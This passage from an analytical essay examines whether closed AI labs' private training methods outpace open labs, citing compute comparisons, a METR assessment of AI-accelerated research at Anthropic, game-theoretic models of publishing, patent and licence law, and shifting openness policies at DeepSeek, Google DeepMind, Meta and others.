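Differences in training compute can make the lag considerably overstate the advantage from private methods, whereas benchmark tuning and borrowed outputs can make it understate that advantage. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came out in January 2026, about five and a half months after OpenAI's GPT-5, and scored 148 on Epoch AI's index against GPT-5's 150. Epoch AI estimates that K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Its more speculative estimate for GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10²⁵, about 11 times as many.

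If methods improve threefold a year, Moonshot's later start would account for a factor of about 1.7. It needed roughly another factor of 7 to come close to GPT-5. Training on stronger models' outputs and tuning to benchmarks could together explain much of that. The estimate for GPT-5 could also be too high, or Moonshot could have had better methods for this kind of model. But the comparison gives no sign that OpenAI's private methods put GPT-5 far ahead of what would be expected from its compute.

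Lambert wrote in Interconnects that the American labs' lead was holding at about six months, although many people would have expected their far greater resources to widen it. Epoch AI's longer record shows more variation, with Chinese models trailing American ones by seven months on average since 2023, but by anywhere from four to 14 months.

The table compares these results with what researchers should expect to see in two extreme cases.

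| Evidence | If private methods mattered a great deal | If they hardly mattered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer effects | Closed labs would get clearly more from the same compute | Open and closed labs would be mixed together | Mixed, but with very uncertain figures for closed labs |
| Catch-up times | Open labs would need years, even with enough compute | Open labs would catch up once they had the compute | Five to nine months, often with less compute |
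| Lag on private tests | A long lag would remain after allowing for compute | Compute and data would explain the lag | Eight to ten months, with no allowance for compute |
| Lag compared with training compute | Open models would trail by more than their compute predicts | They would trail by about what it predicts | They trail by less |

Among released models, the results fit a small or moderate advantage better than a tenfold one. Private methods could still give a larger advantage that rivals partly cancel by training on closed models' outputs. A better test would use private tasks to compare open and closed models whose compute is known, and would exclude developers that had trained on a rival's outputs. No published study has done this, and it would require closed labs to disclose their compute.

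### Whether AI-run research speeds up private progress

Closed labs can use their strongest models for research before anyone else has them. If this speeds up their work, evidence from models released in 2024 or 2025 could understate their current advantage. In April 2026, Epoch AI thought the gains from this use were perhaps noticeable but not decisive, and expected them to grow.

The most detailed evidence since then is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's team spent 11 weeks on the assessment. The team examined test results for released and unreleased models, compute and staffing data, and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

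METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

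The result depends on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and including models from other labs lowers the estimate to 1.4. Outsiders can't check much of the other evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". The company evidently thinks it has private knowledge that rivals could use, though the redactions don't show how much that knowledge is worth.

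Anthropic's statements changed quickly over the year. In its system card for the Mythos model, it put the overall gain to its research "well short of" a factor of two. By November, when it was about to go public, it said it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. That threshold is progress at twice the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that Anthropic has already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. OpenAI has also begun to publish measurements of how coding agents affect its work, and its *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the agents' performance as uneven.

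Overall progress speeds up by less than researchers' productivity does, because experiments still need compute. METR (2026) suggested in a July note that progress would be twice as fast if researchers were about 3.5 times as productive. If the pace of progress grows as a fixed power of productivity, that power is about 0.55, and doubling productivity would make progress about 1.5 times as fast.

METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found no appreciable acceleration in the public record of algorithmic optimization by August. METR called this a puzzle, because researchers had reported strong results from AI-driven optimization in January and labs had announced efficiency gains from their own tools. The labs may be keeping most of their gains private. AI may also speed up routine engineering and tuning much more than the discovery of new algorithms, in which case a faster lab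 would not necessarily have many more secrets.

If AI doubled the pace of private progress and methods still took as long to leak, the lead in the simple model would rise from 1.3 to about 2.0. If open labs, which can use many of the same agents, also doubled their pace, the lead would be about 1.7.

When progress is faster, a lag of the same length means a larger gap in ability. If the pace doubles, a four-month lead represents as much progress as an eight-month lead did before. Epoch AI's estimate of the lag in general ability rose only from three months to four, but the gap in ability may have grown considerably more.

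## Whether open labs will go on publishing

A closed lab can only borrow techniques that somebody publishes. If open labs decide that publishing mainly helps rivals who give nothing back, they may stop, and every lab will then have less to draw on.

### Publishing as a public-goods problem

A published technique is what economists call a public good, because one lab's use leaves just as much for others and the publisher can't shut anyone out. OpenAI's use of FlashAttention doesn't stop Mistral from using it, and the Stanford group could not have published it for only some readers. A closed lab that uses a published technique therefore harms the publisher only if it takes the publisher's customers with a model that the technique helped to improve.

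Suppose two labs each find one technique a year, and a technique is worth $10 million to any lab that uses it. Publishing costs a lab $4 million, because the other lab improves and takes some of its customers. The table shows each lab's net gain in millions of dollars.

| | Lab B publishes | Lab B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A publishes | A 16, B 16 | A 6, B 20 |
| Lab A withholds | A 20, B 6 | A 10, B 10 |

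A and B are each $4 million better off withholding, whatever the other does. Both therefore withhold and get $10 million each, although each would get $16 million if both published.

If the labs face this choice every year, each might publish for as long as the other does. A lab that stopped publishing would gain $4 million once and then lose $6 million in every later year, so it would stop only if it valued next year's money at less than 40% of this year's. But the threat to stop is hard to use against a closed lab, because an open lab that stopped publishing to punish OpenAI would also hurt every open lab that shares its work.

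Publishing may also bring rewards that only the publisher gets. If it earned each lab $5 million in new recruits and customers, A would do better by publishing whether or not B published. A would have $21 million instead of $20 million if B published, and $11 million instead of $10 million if B didn't. But if a closed lab read everything and cost each publisher another $3 million in lost sales, publishing would cost $7 million and earn $5 million, so both open labs would stop. In a single year, the closed lab wouldn't change their choice by publishing something in return, because each lab compares only the costs and rewards of its own publishing.

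### Whether the law could make closed labs give back

An open lab could try to make sharing a condition of using its work. Copyright allows this for code, and in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008) an American appeals court held that a programmer could enforce the conditions of an open-source licence. The GNU General Public License requires anyone who passes on a modified program to provide the source code. A closed lab that runs the program only on its own servers does not pass it on, so it does not have to share its code. A stricter version, the Affero licence, extends the requirement to modified programs that people use over a network.

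Neither licence covers a technique that a lab learns from a paper and programs for itself. American copyright law excludes ideas, procedures and methods of operation. In *SAS Institute v. World Programming* (2012), the EU's highest court held that copyright does not protect what a program does. World Programming had studied SAS's statistical software and written a program that did the same things.

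Leading open labs require very little in return even when they release weights. DeepSeek has used the MIT licence since R1, according to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, so companies can run its models on their own machines without paying or sharing anything. Moonshot's licence for Kimi requires more, but it would not have required Cursor to publish how it trained Composer 2.

Patents can cover methods, and a patent holder would not have to prove that a company copied the method, since independent discovery is usually no defence. American law makes an exception for a company that was using the method commercially at least a year earlier, though generally not if a university owns the patent.

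A patent on a published method can be worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Carnegie Mellon University sued the chip company Marvell over a patented way of reading noisy signals from hard disks, and Marvell settled for $750 million in 2016. The university had unusually good evidence of copying because Marvell's engineers had named some of their code after one of the inventors, Aleksandar Kavcic.

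An AI lab or university would find such a case harder to bring. Researchers who publish first have a year to apply for an American patent, but in Europe they usually lose the right immediately. American courts also reject patents on abstract ideas. In *Recentive Analytics v. Fox* (2025), an appeals court threw out patents on using ordinary machine learning to schedule television broadcasts, though it did not rule out patents on improvements to machine learning itself. The owner of a patent on a training method such as GRPO would also struggle to find out whether a closed lab was using it.

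Developers have also been reluctant to enforce their patents. Google obtained an American patent on the transformer in 2019 but does not seem to have sued any rival model developer over it. OpenAI pledged in 2024 to use its patents only defensively, with some exceptions. This restraint makes sense because these companies all use one another's ideas, so any that sued could expect to be sued in return.

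Open labs could in theory pool their patents and license them free to anyone who publishes. Members of the Open Invention Network have a similar arrangement for the operating system Linux, letting one another use their Linux-related patents for free. This protects them from lawsuits but doesn't require them to publish. The EU's AI Act requires developers to document how they train general-purpose models, but this documentation is mostly for regulators, who have to protect trade secrets. Closed labs are therefore likely to share only what they choose to.

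### What closed labs give back voluntarily

Closed labs do publish some useful work:

| Contribution | What others can use | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Triton (OpenAI) | A language for GPU programs, with many examples | Programs that OpenAI keeps private |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | Weights and architecture | Data mixture and training recipe |
| Gemma (Google) | Weights, architecture and controlled comparisons | Methods that Google uses only for Gemini |
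| verl (ByteDance) | Software for reinforcement learning | The data and settings behind ByteDance's own models |
| System cards (several labs) | Safety tests and their results | Almost everything about training |

Some of these contributions have improved open labs' work, including the attention sinks in DeepSeek V4 and the second version of FlashAttention. ByteDance keeps its best model closed but has published verl and hyper-connections, which DeepSeek then adapted.

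Still, another developer could not learn how to train a leading closed model from anything in the table. The most important methods from companies that are now closed labs are older, such as the transformer and PPO, both from 2017. Open labs continue to build on that work, but closed labs' recent publications add much less to it.

Published methods have helped closed labs a good deal. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) quotes Jerry Tworek, then a research lead at OpenAI, as saying that DeepSeek's GRPO had "in a large way accelerated RL research program of most US research labs". Tworek did not say that OpenAI was one of them, but as a senior researcher at a competitor, he had little reason to exaggerate DeepSeek's contribution.

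### Why open labs publish anyway

Von Hippel and von Krogh (2003), in a paper on open-source software, argued that people will put their own resources into a public good if contributing brings private rewards that free riders don't get. These rewards correspond to the $5 million in the two-lab example, and they vary by publisher.

#### Recruitment and reputation

Liang Wenfeng said in his 2024 interview, translated by ChinaTalk, that DeepSeek lost nothing by publishing papers. He said that researchers felt a sense of accomplishment when others followed their work, and that contributing earned the company respect. He thought DeepSeek's lasting advantage was its team, which keeps what it learned while developing a method even after others have copied it. He also wanted China to become "a contributor instead of freeriding" on Western research.

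In 2025, Google DeepMind made publication harder, which offers a rough test of how much publishing matters for recruitment. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports figures from Zeki Data, a company that tracks technical staff. DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. Zeki's researchers think the publication rules may have contributed to the decline.

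Judging by the same figures, other causes seem to have mattered more. In 2025 OpenAI hired 5.7 people for each one who left, and Anthropic hired 22, although both are secretive about their methods. Of the people who left DeepMind in the latest 12 months, 60% went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. Current and former staff also told Nolan about better pay elsewhere, low morale and the appeal of shares in companies that had not yet gone public. DeepSeek can't match the closed labs' salaries, so it probably has a greater need than they do to attract staff by letting them publish.

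#### Help from outsiders

Labs that publish can also benefit when others improve their methods. Henkel (2006) studied companies that use Linux inside devices such as phones and industrial machines. Many published part of their own code and kept the rest secret, a practice Henkel called selective revealing. One reason was to get other firms to help develop the published code further.

Mark Zuckerberg gave a similar reason in his July 2024 essay *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. Epoch AI lists improvements from the wider AI community among his arguments for open models, along with privacy and the safety benefits of many people examining a model. Zuckerberg also wrote that, unlike closed developers, Meta did not make its money by selling access to models. That argument weakened when Meta began selling access to Muse Spark 1.1.

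#### Selling something else

A company can profit from publishing if it sells something that becomes more valuable when the technique spreads. In *Democratizing Innovation* (2005), von Hippel describes how IBM developed a process for making chips with copper wiring and, after a delay, revealed more and more of it to equipment suppliers and rival chipmakers. IBM needed the suppliers to build machines for the process, and the suppliers had more reason to build them if other companies would buy the machines too.

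Nvidia's reason is even simpler, since it sells chips that developers need to train and run open models. Fortune reported in September 2026 that Nvidia was acquiring Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, for $13 billion. Cloud companies benefit too, because they can charge for running open models they didn't train.

DeepSeek sells access to the same models it gives away. *Revisiting Liang Wenfeng’s Four-Hour Transcript From a 2030 Vantage Point* (Wu, 2026) translates the leaked transcript of Liang's meeting with investors. Liang said that open source had no effect on DeepSeek's business model, since other companies could not easily match its running costs. He was willing to help Alibaba, Zhipu and Moonshot improve because he thought DeepSeek lost nothing by it. In terms of the two-lab example, he thinks DeepSeek gives up almost nothing by publishing.

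Liang's remarks on prices give this some support. He said customers would use almost as many tokens if DeepSeek doubled its price, though he was speaking to investors. If he is right, other companies that host DeepSeek's models were not taking much of its business. ChinaTalk also cites DeepSeek's figure of $562,027 in daily revenue for R1 in February 2025, with a profit equal to 545% of costs. DeepSeek called the revenue theoretical because the figure assumed users paid full price for everything.

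#### Governments and universities

The American and Chinese governments both encouraged open models in policy documents in the summer of 2025. For Chinese labs, the shortage of chips is probably a stronger incentive to publish than official encouragement. Hugging Face argues that the shortage made sharing a practical way to speed up research, because labs could build on existing work instead of repeating it. Liang told investors that the government "won't give us a cent". ChinaTalk warns against taking this literally, but notes that he sees value in supporting China's technological independence, which is partly why DeepSeek buys Huawei chips.

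University researchers have the most reliable reason to publish, because their jobs and grants depend on it and they usually have no product that a closed lab could undercut. They would probably keep publishing even if every company stopped, but they could rarely afford to test their ideas in very large models. Closed labs would then have to run more of those tests themselves.

### What developers changed in 2025 and 2026

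Google DeepMind made the clearest move towards secrecy. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that the company had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and that researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), the newspaper spoke to seven current and former DeepMind scientists. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) reports that one current researcher could not imagine the company releasing the transformer paper now. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing.

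An embargo is a form of selective revealing, since the company eventually publishes but chooses when. If a method lasts about two years, as latent attention did at DeepSeek, a six-month embargo would deprive other labs of a quarter of the time in which they could benefit from it.

Other developers moved both towards and away from openness. In July 2025, a year after his essay, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced, and its mixed releases followed in 2026. Epoch AI saw signs in April 2026 that Alibaba was moving further towards closed releases. Baidu, however, gave up its commitment to closed models with ERNIE 4.5 and cited DeepSeek as a reason. Sam Altman said in early 2025 that OpenAI might be on the "wrong side of history" (Chuang, 2025), and the company released gpt-oss later that year.

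These announcements mostly concern weights. A closed lab that wants to improve its own training benefits more from published methods than from weights. A company can change its policy on either one without changing the other. Google published the methods behind many models whose weights it kept. Several Chinese labs have recently also described the engineering of their systems. Moonshot published Mooncake, which uses separate machines for reading a user's prompt and for writing the answer, because reading mainly needs arithmetic and writing mainly needs fast memory.

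A company can release its models' weights and still score low on transparency. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) rates 13 companies on 100 criteria. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which both release weights, scored 32 and 26. Google and OpenAI scored zero for information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that companies' average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37. Part of the fall comes from stricter criteria, so it overstates how much less companies disclosed. IBM and Writer, however, scored higher under the stricter criteria. Many criteria also cover matters other than methods, such as how people use a model, so DeepSeek can score badly despite its detailed technical reports. The scores are therefore better evidence of a general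 decline in openness than of a decline in published methods.

### Whether companies publish fewer methods

Companies are not publishing fewer papers overall. Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, counted AI preprints, which are papers posted online, usually before peer review.

| Authors | 2021 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic only | 5,241 | 18,335 | 3.5 times |
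| Industry only | 729 | 2,594 | 3.6 times |
| Both | 2,528 | 7,441 | 2.9 times |

More than a third of the papers from 2025 could not be classified, so small differences in growth mean little. But a large fall in industry publishing would probably be visible.

At the leading conferences, however, the share of papers with industry authors or funding has fallen. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) used language models to examine 56,800 papers from 2014 to 2024, and found that the share with at least one industry author has declined since a peak between 2018 and 2021. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that the share funded by large technology companies fell from 11% in 2020 to 9% in 2022. Both declines began before DeepMind tightened its rules. The number of conference papers grew tenfold from 2014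 to 2024, so a smaller share can still mean more papers.

Published papers have become more useful to readers. Coakley and colleagues found that the share of experimental papers with public code rose from 13% to 69%. Since 2018, teams with industry authors have also tended to document their experiments more fully than purely academic teams. The researchers suggest that companies may now publish mainly work that no longer gives them a competitive edge. If so, companies could be documenting minor results thoroughly while keeping more of their important ones secret.

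These counts don't measure the value of what companies publish. The transformer paper would count once, and so would a paper on a small improvement to an old test. Nobody has yet counted how many major training methods companies publish each year, and an accurate count would also require knowing how many they keep secret.

### How much depends on a few companies

The supply of methods already tested in very large models depends heavily on a few companies, especially DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu, so DeepSeek's intentions matter a great deal. Liang has become slightly less definite about them. In 2024 he said that DeepSeek would not become closed. In 2026 he told investors that its strongest model "may also be open-sourced", in Wu's translation. Reuters' *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* describes the company as likely to keep its most advanced models open. The difference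 in wording could easily come from informal speech or translation.

A change in DeepSeek's finances is firmer evidence that its incentives could shift. It has taken outside investment for the first time, at a valuation of about $52 billion, and Liang spoke of business revenue in the hundreds of millions of dollars. A company with more customers has more to lose when rivals improve, and one that is already famous gains less from another well-received paper. For now, Liang believes DeepSeek's skill at running models cheaply protects its sales. If other hosts matched its costs, he would have a much stronger commercial reason to withhold the next method.
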